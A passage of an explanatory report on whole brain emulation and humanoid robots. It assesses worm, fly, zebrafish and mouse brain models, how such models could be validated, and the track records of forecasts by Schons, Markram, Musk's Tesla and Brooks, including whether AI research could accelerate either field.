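Zanichelli and colleagues' computing estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so the emulations they describe could not form new memories. Such an emulation might at best resemble a person with severe amnesia, who can follow a sentence but won't remember the conversation an hour later.

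Plasticity is hard to model accurately because a detailed scan captures each synapse only once, and no method can track the same synapses over weeks throughout a working mammalian brain. The rules governing how synapses change also depend on chemistry that a wiring map doesn't show. For example, benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories without first rewiring the brain. A model with slightly wrong rules might therefore behave normally at first and gradually develop a different personality, which tests lasting a few minutes would not detect.

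### What does copying one person add?

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. They can fill a damaged region in one brain's scan with data from another brain, and give most synapses a typical strength. These substitutions wouldn't work for uploading a specific person, whose memories probably depend on which of their synapses are strong. An upload would require a nearly complete map of that person's well-preserved brain, and researchers would have only one chance to make it.

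Some of the work would also have to start while the person was alive. Barcoding the neurons would require infecting almost all of them with an engineered virus. Recordings from the same brain would help set its parameters, but electrodes could sample only a tiny fraction of its cells. The rules of plasticity are probably similar enough between people that most could be worked out on generic models, although genetic differences might require some adjustment.

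Several projects already build personal brain models, usually called "digital twins". EBRAINS's *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins* explains the common method. Researchers use a person's scans to divide the brain into regions and find the main connections between them. They then give each region a formula for the average activity of large groups of neurons, and adjust the model to fit recordings of that person. 张梦然's *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (2026) reports that an international team has made nearly 7,000 such twins to study ageing and dementia. Each twin has 90 regions, which is almost a billion neurons per region. These models may well prove medically useful, but they contain no individual synapses and therefore none of a person's memories. Stanford University is planning another digital twin, to be trained on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital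 twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its feasibility and usefulness.

A recent review of the field sensibly proposes judging digital twins by how much of one living brain researchers can keep measuring, rather than by how many neurons they simulate. A twin stays connected to the biological brain through data, according to the University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads digital twin brain review*. An upload made from a dead brain would have no such connection, so nobody could correct its errors with new measurements, and it would have to keep changing through its own plasticity.

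An upload would also need some kind of body, real or simulated, and people disagree about how closely it must match the original. Motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of a particular person's limbs, and hormones affect mood and temperament, which suggests the match must be close. But people lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through cochlear implants without becoming someone else. A generic body might therefore be enough if the emulation could adapt to it, though adapting would again require working plasticity.

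Finally, an upload would be harder to test than a generic emulation, which researchers could compare with any number of living people. An upload would have only one original, who would be dead, so family and friends would have to question it about the past. They could check only memories they shared or had some record of.

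## How faithfully do computer models reproduce the brains of small animals?

Researchers can test models of worm, fly and fish larva brains in ways that are impossible with a person. They can map an animal's whole nervous system, record activity in a large part of it, switch single neurons on or off, and repeat the experiment on another animal. If models built from wiring maps fail in these animals, there is little reason to trust a human brain model built the same way.

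The table shows how far mapping and recording had got by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of every synapse | Neurons recorded individually at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | Complete, from several worms | About half |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Mainly those in the upper third of the brain |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Images complete, tracing unfinished | 70–80% |
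| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. The 1986 map of its nervous system took about 15 years and combined data from five animals. That matters because up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

The neurons of a crawling worm are very hard to record under a microscope because its head, which is about 50 micrometres wide, swings nearly twice that distance every second. Schons says no current software can follow the body as it bends into waves, circles and loops. Researchers can hold the worm still, but then they learn little about how its brain controls crawling. Schons estimates that the best recordings capture about half the neurons in immobilised worms and under a third in crawling ones. Zanichelli and colleagues give a higher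 figure for freely moving worms, about 150 head neurons, but those recordings lasted only 16 minutes and captured fewer than two images a second.

The most detailed worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), has 136 neurons that control a virtual body with 96 muscles. Each neuron is divided into tiny compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel. The body's movements change what the worm senses, which changes the neurons' activity. With this feedback, the virtual worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

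BAAIWorm's builders compared five of the model neurons with electrical recordings from real cells. They also compared which neurons tend to be active together in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlation between two neurons was typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a loose fit, especially as the builders had adjusted the synapses to improve it. Real worms learn, sleep and look for mates, and the model does none of these. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reasonably describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than of the complete nervous system.

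Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm's brain for forty years but haven't produced a digital worm, so sceptics often ask why anyone should expect a digital human. Schons replies that researchers lacked data, not computing power, since a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. The evidence supports him on this. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and recordings are still scarce. One group trained a neural network on recordings from 284 worms, and it could predict their brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the group's trend holds, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

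But the reply doesn't address the more important part of the objection, that researchers couldn't learn from the map what the neurons do. In 2023 another group activated neurons one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. A human emulation would have to rely even more heavily on its map. The worm may be an unusually hard case, since most of its neurons send graded signals instead of pulses. Flies are a better test of how useful a map can be.

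### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Correcting the software's tracing took 33 person-years. Two newer maps, one from a male and one from a female, add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move its legs. The male map has about 166,000 neurons and appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2026. Running a network of this size is no longer difficult. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits one on a single chip.

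Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the FlyWire map to build the Berkeley feeding model mentioned earlier, which has 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage $v$, in millivolts, rises with the incoming signal $g$ and leaks back towards a resting level of −52:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v + 52)}{20}$$

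Time $t$ is in milliseconds. When $v$ passes −45, the neuron fires and its voltage drops back to −52. Just under two milliseconds later, the $g$ of each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 for every synapse between them, or falls by that amount if the synapses are inhibitory. This change fades over a few milliseconds. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire, or fewer if they were active repeatedly.

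The team took all the other numbers from earlier research and adjusted only the 0.275. They chose a value at which sugar strongly activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. They then compared 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, and 91% of the predictions were right.

That percentage makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Of the 164 predictions, 106 came from a single experiment, in which the researchers used light to activate one type of neuron at a time and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 did. It missed four others, so 101 of the 106 predictions were correct. But someone who guessed "no effect" every time would have been right 92 times. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84% of the time.

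The model's unexpected predictions that proved correct are more impressive. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, and when the team activated them in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. The model also made a correct prediction about grooming, which the team had not used to set the 0.275. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from real flies confirmed this.

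The model's main weakness is that every neuron is silent until something stimulates it. Activating an inhibitory neuron therefore does nothing unless other neurons are already firing, which explains some of the wrong predictions. Even a strong sugar signal activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Shiu and colleagues tested a few pathways through the brain, and we can infer little from their success about how the rest of it works.

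Another 2024 model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, covers about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. The researchers fixed the connections to match the map and trained the remaining 734 settings until the network could detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons then responded to brightness and direction of motion much as the same types do in real flies. This is good evidence that knowing a region's wiring and purpose can reveal what its neurons do. The method would be harder to apply to regions whose purpose is less clear.

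### Can the fly's wiring control a body?

In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) published perhaps the most revealing fly test, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated the female brain-and-nerve-cord map, which has about 172,000 cells, and kept the settings of Shiu and colleagues unchanged. They defined success in advance for 15 pathways with known functions. Their control was a network in which each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

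Seven of the 15 pathways passed. Signals generally got through if a pathway supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses. Some of the failures reflect gaps in the map. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump is linked to a leg motor neuron partly by direct electrical contacts, which the map doesn't include. The signal got through once the researchers added these by hand. A simulated odour activated 68% of the cells in the main memory centre, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. To fix this, the team had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

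The team also connected the network to a virtual body and placed it in arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour. The virtual fly reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% with the shuffled wiring. When the researchers replayed its leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%.

The network produced only part of the behaviour behind these numbers. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the left and right and worked out which way to turn, and the body model supplied the walking movements. The network's main contribution to steering towards odours was a single number for how attractive the odour was. In one arena, the researchers removed the memory centre that produces this number, and the fly no longer reached any of the three sources. When they used a fixed number instead, it reached all three again. The real wiring therefore produced a sensible level of attraction, which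 the shuffled wiring did not, but the experiment doesn't show that the wiring can steer a fly.

The learning result has a similar limitation, because the virtual flies learned to connect the odour with punishment only in the version with the weakened smell synapses. The team let one class of synapse weaken whenever a punishment signal arrived, and afterwards none of 20 virtual flies approached the odour. In the original network, though, punishment without the odour was just as effective, so the flies had not learned to connect the two.

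Other work also suggests looking closely at how the brain and body are linked. According to *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes survive when engineered parts produce the movement, but coordination needs stand-ins. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the fly the start-up Eon Systems announced as "uploaded" in March 2026 relied on ready-made walking and grooming routines. A virtual fly body later walked normally when researchers connected it to a worm's wiring through a trained interface.

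### The zebrafish larva

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can film almost the entire brain at once. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded 71,721 neurons in one larva for two hours, with a new picture every 0.9 seconds. They held its head still and showed it nine kinds of visual scene, including flashes and moving patterns. They then turned the recording into a public test. A model receives either four or 256 pictures' worth of activity and has to predict the next 32, or about half a minute. Its score is the average error over all $N$ neurons:

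$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\hat{a}_n - a_n\right|$$

where $\hat{a}_n$ is the predicted activity of neuron $n$ and $a_n$ is the recorded activity. Lower is better.

*Aster* (2026) reports that the best model designed by people had an error of 0.0182 when predicting the next picture from the previous four. Aster, an AI system for scientific research, produced a model that matched this error with 190 times less computing. The error is hard to interpret on its own because neurons that are usually quiet are easy to predict and keep the average low. Lueckmann and colleagues found that their models generally beat simple guesses, such as assuming that each neuron would continue at its recent average, but still had room to improve. Pretraining one of the models on recordings from two other fish didn't help.

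Models like these are simulations in the strict sense, however accurate they become, because they are based on patterns in the recording and do not include the brain's wiring. The same fish could eventually provide the wiring too, because the team imaged its brain after the recording in enough detail to trace every synapse. If the map is completed, the fish would be the first vertebrate with both a whole-brain recording and a matching wiring map. Specialists were still correcting the tracing in March 2025. That September, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the map in about a year, which would mean late 2026.

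A smaller study gives some idea of what this combination could offer. Researchers mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish larva's brainstem, including a circuit that holds the eyes steady, and built a very simple model from the connections. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, measured in 20 other fish. This suggests that researchers can learn something about a whole species from one animal's map, at least for a circuit whose job they already understand.

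### The mouse

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium first recorded about 75,000 neurons there over six days, then imaged the tissue and published the results in 2025. The block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, but people have fully checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Many of the block's connections come from neurons outside it, so anyone simulating it has to make up much of its input.

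In September 2025, researchers were aiming to map blocks of 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. Schons thinks newer methods could map the whole brain in about five years for $100 million. That may be possible, but so far these methods have produced detailed maps only of small pieces of tissue. Models also cover only parts of the brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the example of a model with 230,000 neurons from the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the neurons in a mouse brain.

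### What would a validated emulation have to show?

Nobody has produced a validated emulation of any animal. In May 2026 the Allen Institute still described full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish as years away. As of late 2025, no fly model had even sustained natural resting activity across the whole brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues want models to be tested on behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, as well as on predictions of brain activity. Interference is probably the most informative test, because a model that predicts normal activity for the wrong reasons is unlikely to predict what happens when someone silences a neuron. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests models on a simulated zebrafish whose rules are known. Each model gets one score for predicting the activity and separate scores for recovering the rules that produced it.

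A convincing trial would start with a model that its builders could no longer adjust. Outsiders would choose which neurons to silence and which situations to put the animal in, and some runs would last days to test learning. To check the model's role in behaviour, they would also replace it with a version with shuffled wiring, and then with a few simple rules. If the virtual animal behaved just as well, the brain model wasn't responsible for the behaviour.

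The trial would also need a standard for how close is close enough, because two real animals never behave identically. One option is to compare the model with a second animal. Let $E_0$ be the error of a simple guess, $E_m$ the model's error, and $E_a$ the error from using one animal's responses to predict another's. Then

$$F = \frac{E_0 - E_m}{E_0 - E_a}$$

is 0 if the model is no better than the guess, and 1 if it predicts an animal as well as another member of the species does. If the guess is off by 10 units, the second animal by 4 and the model by 7, $F$ is 0.5.

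A generic emulation of a fly should score about 1, and an upload of one particular fly should score higher. Even genetically identical flies differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and each fly's preference lasts for days, so turning would be a convenient first test.

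## What dates do experts and companies give, and how have earlier dates fared?

On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders to expect "a very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the last quarter of 2027. He also predicted that every American home would have at least one, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026). Schons puts the first emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s. Both men want their technology to succeed, and people have given confident dates for both technologies before.

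### Who expects what, and when?

Tesla gave its other current date for Optimus, its humanoid robot, on an earnings call in October. Lambert (2026) describes the call in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

Among the sceptics, Brooks has an unusually long public record. He published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade them every year until 2050. For many events, he predicted only that they wouldn't happen before a given year. The latest grades are in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

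Two larger groups have also given dates for brain uploading. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. By 2025, 173 forecasters had answered *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores volunteers' predictions. The page for another Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), shows the range of their answers.

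| Who, and when | Event | Date | Stated uncertainty | Gains from an early date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2026 | First Optimus deliveries to other companies | About the end of 2027 | Hands, durability and AI still need work | Yes |
| Tesla, December 2026 | A useful Optimus made at scale | About October–December 2027 | None given | Yes |
| Agility Robotics, 2026 | Digit 5 ships, for work near people without barriers | 2027 | None given | Yes |
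| A humanoid company's chief executive, cited by Brooks in January 2026 | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 | None given | Yes |
| Barclays and Morgan Stanley, cited by KSL in December 2026 | A humanoid market of $200 billion (Barclays) or $5 trillion (Morgan Stanley) | 2035 (Barclays) or 2050 (Morgan Stanley) | None given | Indirectly, through clients who invest |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest | He added "I hope!" to the later date | No, he sells wheeled robots |
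| Brooks, 2018 | A robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | 2030 at the earliest, or 2035 for an affordable one | No latest date | No |
| Brooks, March 2025 | Robot hands in use approach human dexterity, and walking humanoids are safe at close quarters | Not by 2036 | New kinds of mechanism could change the safety part | No |
| Schons, 2026 | Accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's | 2029–2034 | Depends on about $100 million of funding | Partly, he works in the field and argues for funding |
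| Schons, 2026 | First convincing mouse emulation, for about $1 billion | 2030s | Could take ten years longer and cost ten times as much | Partly |
| Schons, 2026 | First generic human emulation, for tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much | Partly |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | Full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish, then of a human | 2029–2034, then "a few decades away" | None given | Partly, it does this research |
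| Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 | Emulation of a worm, a mouse and a human | About 2045, 2065 and 2125 | These are medians | Mostly no |
| Metaculus, 2025 | First full human emulation | November 2073 | January 2042 to 2207 | No |

None of the robot makers here gives a date for general humanoid capability. Tesla says its first outside customers will use Optimus for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock, so it could meet its date with a robot that does two or three such jobs well. The banks forecast revenue, which depends on price as well as the number sold and includes robots used for entertainment, such as dancing in shopping centres. A $200 billion market could mean ten million robots at $20,000 each or two million at $100,000.

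The claim about 10% of households is easier to check. The United States has about 130 million households, so 10% would need 13 million robots. If makers ship as many humanoids in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, the world total for the year will be about 54,000. Even if every robot went to an American home, shipments would then have to grow about 3.6-fold every year through 2030. They grew roughly 3.4-fold in 2026, but from a very small base, and mostly because of demand for shows, research and data collection. Brooks calls the claim implausible, and he seems to be right.

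Several of the brain forecasts come from the same group of people. Schons led the team behind *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute is one of its authors, which probably explains why both give three to eight years for a fly brain. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, gives the mid-2040s as the earliest date for emulating a human brain without much stronger AI. It relies mainly on the same report, so these three forecasts are closer to a single forecast than to three independent ones.

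The surveyed neuroscientists are far more pessimistic, with a median date for a worm only a few years before Schons's date for a human. Some of the gap may come from definitions. The survey presented emulation as a possible test of whether brain structure stores memories, so many respondents probably pictured a copy that keeps the original's memories, while Schons means a generic brain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 8% of those invited responded, even with a reward of $20 or $75. One co-author of the survey works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death.

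The median dates could also fall between two groups of respondents. When asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would still contain memories that someone could in theory decode, respondents gave a median answer of 41%, but their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. If they split in the same way over dates, few may expect a human emulation around 2125.

Schons's date for emulating a mouse brain looks hard to meet. Researchers must first map the brain, and the McGovern Institute reports an estimate that a complete mouse map will take another 10 to 15 years. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a full map by 2033. An emulation in the 2030s would therefore need the faster methods Schons favours to work on a whole brain soon. In 2023 Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd,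 but new methods for imaging and tracing neurons helped change his mind.

A fly emulation is near-term by these forecasts, and a mouse emulation might be. Schons's main date for a human emulation is just before 2050, but his error bars extend into the 2090s, and both larger groups chose far-future dates.

### Markram's simulated human brain

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. He ran the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, and had done respected experiments on synapses. Three years later, he wrote in the Scientific American article *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that the first simulations could be running by the end of the decade. His larger Human Brain Project, involving about 130 universities, was then competing for up to €1 billion from the European Union.

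Markram had some grounds for optimism. In 2005, modelling one neuron took a powerful computer and a three-year doctorate. By 2008 his team was running a model of a column of rat cortex, about half a millimetre across, with tens of thousands of neurons. When they gave it a simulated electrical pulse, activity spread between its layers and continued after the pulse ended, much as it does in a slice of living brain. Markram expected computers to be a thousand times faster around 2020, which he thought would be enough to model a human brain cell by cell.

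Markram was nearly right about the computers, since the first officially ranked machine of that speed appeared in 2022. The biology was the problem, because nobody could measure the connections between human neurons. He planned instead to work out the rules by which brains wire themselves and apply them in software, which he described as far more manageable than measuring every connection.

Blue Brain never came close to modeling a whole human brain. In 2015 it published a detailed reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat, roughly one for every 2.8 million in a human brain. A later model had 4.2 million neurons, which Markram counted as about 2% of a rat's brain. The project ended in 2024.

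The Human Brain Project won its European funding in 2013. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising its aims and management, and Markram lost his place in the leadership in a reorganisation. The project finished in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, modelling software and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, all of which scientists still use, but it did not produce the simulation Markram had described.

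It is hard to say how late Markram's promise is. In 2024, five years after his deadline, the team at Fudan University simulated a human brain in a loose sense by running a network with 86 billion neurons, but its wiring was mostly guesswork. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued early on that Blue Brain had no clear test for success, in a book excerpt published as Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Markram had already shown why it needed one. When a competitor at IBM announced a simulated cat brain in 2009, he called it a "scam" in a letter that he copied to reporters, complaining that its neurons were far too simple. By the standard he applied to IBM, the Fudan network would not have kept his promise.

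Schons's forecast is better made than Markram's was, because it has intermediate steps, costs and wide error bars, and its human date depends on success with a small animal first. If there is no accurate emulation of a fly or a fish larva by 2034, that would be a reason to push the later dates back. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) notes that supporters already expected emulation "in the next few decades". A human emulation in the late 2040s would still roughly fit that, so they haven't yet been proved wrong. But twelve years later, the Allen Institute also describes it as a few decades away.

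### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Musk announced Optimus in August 2021 and has given many dates for it since, usually on stage or in calls with investors.

| When he spoke | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production, hopefully in 2023 | No production that year |
| September 2022 | Ready to take orders in three to five years | Tesla had not opened orders by December 2026 |
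| April 2024 | Useful factory work by the end of 2024, and perhaps outside sales by the end of 2025 | Only trial tasks in Tesla's factories, and no outside sales |
| January 2025 | Several thousand robots doing useful work by the end of 2025, and outside deliveries in the second half of 2026 | At most a few hundred robots shipped in 2025, and outside deliveries moved to about the end of 2027 |

In January 2026 Musk acknowledged that Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus in any material way. Tesla met its target for a prototype but missed nearly all its later targets for production, useful work and sales. Musk's vaguest forecast, three to five years from September 2022, has held up best. It runs to September 2027, only a few months before Tesla's current date for deliveries.

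One way to measure the delays is to compare how far a target moves with how much time passes. In April 2024 Musk hoped for outside sales by the end of 2025, which was 20 months away. In October 2026 he expected deliveries around the end of 2027, 14 months away. The target moved 24 months while 30 months went by, so the rate of slippage is

$$s = \frac{24}{30} = 0.8$$

If a target is $r$ months away and keeps slipping at the rate $s$, the real wait is

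$$W = \frac{r}{1-s}$$

With $r = 14$ and $s = 0.8$, deliveries would begin after 70 months, in August 2032. This calculation is far too crude to be a forecast. The date would be late 2030 if $s$ were 0.7 and 2038 if it were 0.9, and one good redesign of the hand could end the delays at once. But the calculation is a reason to treat the end of 2027 as the earliest plausible date rather than the most likely one.

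Tesla has begun early production of humanoid robots and installed most of a line designed to make a million a year, according to Owens (2026) in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. Musk said reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer". Tesla also has an interim target of 1,000 robots a week, about a twentieth of the full rate, but Schurman (2026) gives no firm date for it in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, so the part in shortest supply limits production. Tesla has not disclosed production numbers, orders or revenue for the robots, as 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

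The October and December statements are also hard to reconcile. 易's report of the October call warns against expecting large-scale sales in 2027. Six weeks later Musk told shareholders that a useful robot made at scale would arrive around the end of 2027. These could both be true if Tesla keeps most of the robots. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, because it has no robots in use that collect data the way its cars do. A line making 1,000 a week would take ten to twenty weeks to fill the academy, so Tesla could make robots at scale for that long without selling any.

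Musk has strong reasons to sound optimistic. At the December meeting he said Optimus might eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The robot currently brings in none, and the company's profit fell 43% in the third quarter. Still, he was fairly frank in October about the unsolved problems. He said the robot must not wear out after a month of use, and an Optimus engineer named the hand and its custom gears as particular difficulties. Brooks, who argues the other side, has emphasised the same problems.

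### How has Brooks done?

Brooks says his 2018 predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. This is broadly fair, but he is judging his own predictions, and many of them are easy to get right. A prediction that dexterous hands won't be generally available before 2030 succeeds whether they arrive in 2031, in 2090 or never, and fails only if progress is unexpectedly fast. Such predictions are a good test of whether the optimists' dates were too early, but a poor test of whether Brooks knows when things will happen.

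Brooks's prediction about hands looks likely to prove right. In 2018 he wrote that the robot hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. In January 2026 he added that suction grippers had become much better since then, but that progress on jointed hands had been very slow. Research robots have since separated playing cards and used syringes, but these laboratory results don't mean that any factory can buy such a hand. Brooks also predicted that good robot hands would be widely available by 2040, which is a bolder claim. If hands remain "pathetic" beside human ones beyond 2036, as he predicted in 2025, they would have about four years to reach that point.

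He also predicted in 2018 that before 2026 nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. In his July 2026 update, he wrote that there had still been no laboratory demonstration. He dismissed the homes in videos of humanoid robots as film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people.

Two months later Figure published its Helix 2.5 tests in 30 real homes, so his remark about film sets is now out of date for at least one company. But Figure did not score the robot on climbing steps or squeezing past furniture. A robot could make a bed in all 30 homes and still fail in a house where it had to climb stairs to the bedroom. Brooks's verdict therefore still holds, though the case for it is weaker than it was in July. A successful demonstration in late 2026 would be consistent with his original date, which allowed for one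 from 2026 onwards.

Brooks sometimes understates what robots can do now. In January 2026 he wrote that the robots of many humanoid companies had not demonstrated "any practical work". By then Figure's robots had spent months loading parts at BMW and Digit was moving boxes for GXO, both of which are narrow but practical jobs.

He was also too optimistic at times. He expected a laboratory to demonstrate a robot by about 2025 that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He now doubts that anyone will deploy one this decade. He had also hoped that governments would pay for basic research on robots that help old people wash or get out of bed, but says this didn't happen.

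### Where were the sceptics too slow?

In 2018 Brooks predicted that between 2023 and 2027 researchers would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. He expected it to grow out of work already published. He counts large language models as a success for this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. His timing was good, but counting them as a success is generous, because language models use deep learning on a much larger scale rather than moving beyond it.

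He also failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX, which Musk also runs. Its Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, an increase of about 38% a year. The company's larger rocket, Starship, had still not reached orbit by then. Musk's record is therefore a reason to expect delays, but not to assume that a late product will never arrive.

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would match people at various tasks. The researchers' median forecasts were too late for writing essays and running, and too early for folding laundry. They expected AI to write a good school essay in 2026, but chatbots could do it by about 2023. They expected a two-legged robot to beat human runners over five kilometres in about 2028, but in April 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon faster than the human record. They expected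 a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about 2022. Robots can now fold most garments, but there is little evidence that they match a shop worker's speed.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described part of this pattern in 1988, when he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults in intelligence tests and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at walking and grasping. Walking has since become much easier for robots, so the pattern does not always hold, though grasping still largely fits it.

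Brooks gives another reason why success in one field is weak evidence of success in the next. He argues that people confuse the speeds of new research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy. A chatbot reaches millions of users through phones they already own, but a humanoid needs motors, gears, a factory and somebody to repair it, so even a breakthrough in its software would take years to reach most workplaces.

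Driverless taxis are probably a better comparison for humanoids than chatbots. In 2018 Brooks said driverless taxis would not operate in ten major American cities before 2025. Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so those who called driverless cars a fantasy were wrong. But the service arrived years later than many companies had promised, and it still relies on remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 traffic lights that had gone dark. Some sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests piled up until stationary taxis blocked junctions. Humanoids could follow a similar path, doing useful work in a growing number of places with human help that customers rarely see.

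Brain emulation has no comparison as close as this. Computer hardware arrived roughly when Markram expected, and the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen enormously since the 1980s, so people who doubted those trends would have predicted this progress too late. But neither trend measures whether a model behaves like the animal. The most important record is of validated emulations, and there are none yet from which to estimate a rate.

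Some robot forecasts can be checked much sooner. In October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance would come out within a month or two. The video would be weak evidence of reliability, but it is easy to check whether it comes out on time. Paying customers outside Tesla by the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence, especially if they order more robots after a few months of use.

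## Could AI research bring either technology forward?

Most forecasts for humanoid robots and brain emulation assume that research will continue at roughly its past pace, but AI could make it much faster. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of AI research. If they become equally good at robotics and neuroscience, both technologies may arrive much earlier than forecast.

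*The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, by a writer at the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI can do a human researcher's job, companies can run as many copies as their computers allow, while both the computers and the AI keep improving. Even if total AI thinking only tripled each year, which the author considers far below current trends, it would grow nearly 60,000-fold in a decade. Economic growth depends heavily on new ideas, and the author's colleagues calculate that this increase could fit a hundred years of growth into ten. Better robots would follow, and then an "industrial explosion". If brain research also sped up tenfold, the 47 years until Metaculus's median date for a human emulation would shrink to less than five.

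But thinking is only part of research. Suppose a project needs $P$ years of physical work that has to happen in sequence and $C$ years of thinking, and AI makes the thinking $k$ times faster. The project then takes

$$T = P + \frac{C}{k}$$

Schons's date for a human emulation is about 22 years away. Nobody has measured how much of that time is physical work, but if half of it is, the work would still take 11 years even if AI made the thinking instant. For an emulation to be finished by the end of 2036, physical work could make up at most about 45% of the 22 years if the thinking were instant, or 39% if AI made it ten times faster.

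AI also improves fastest where it can check its own answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but testing whether a robot's grip holds or a brain model is right takes an experiment.

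### Robot software is already speeding up

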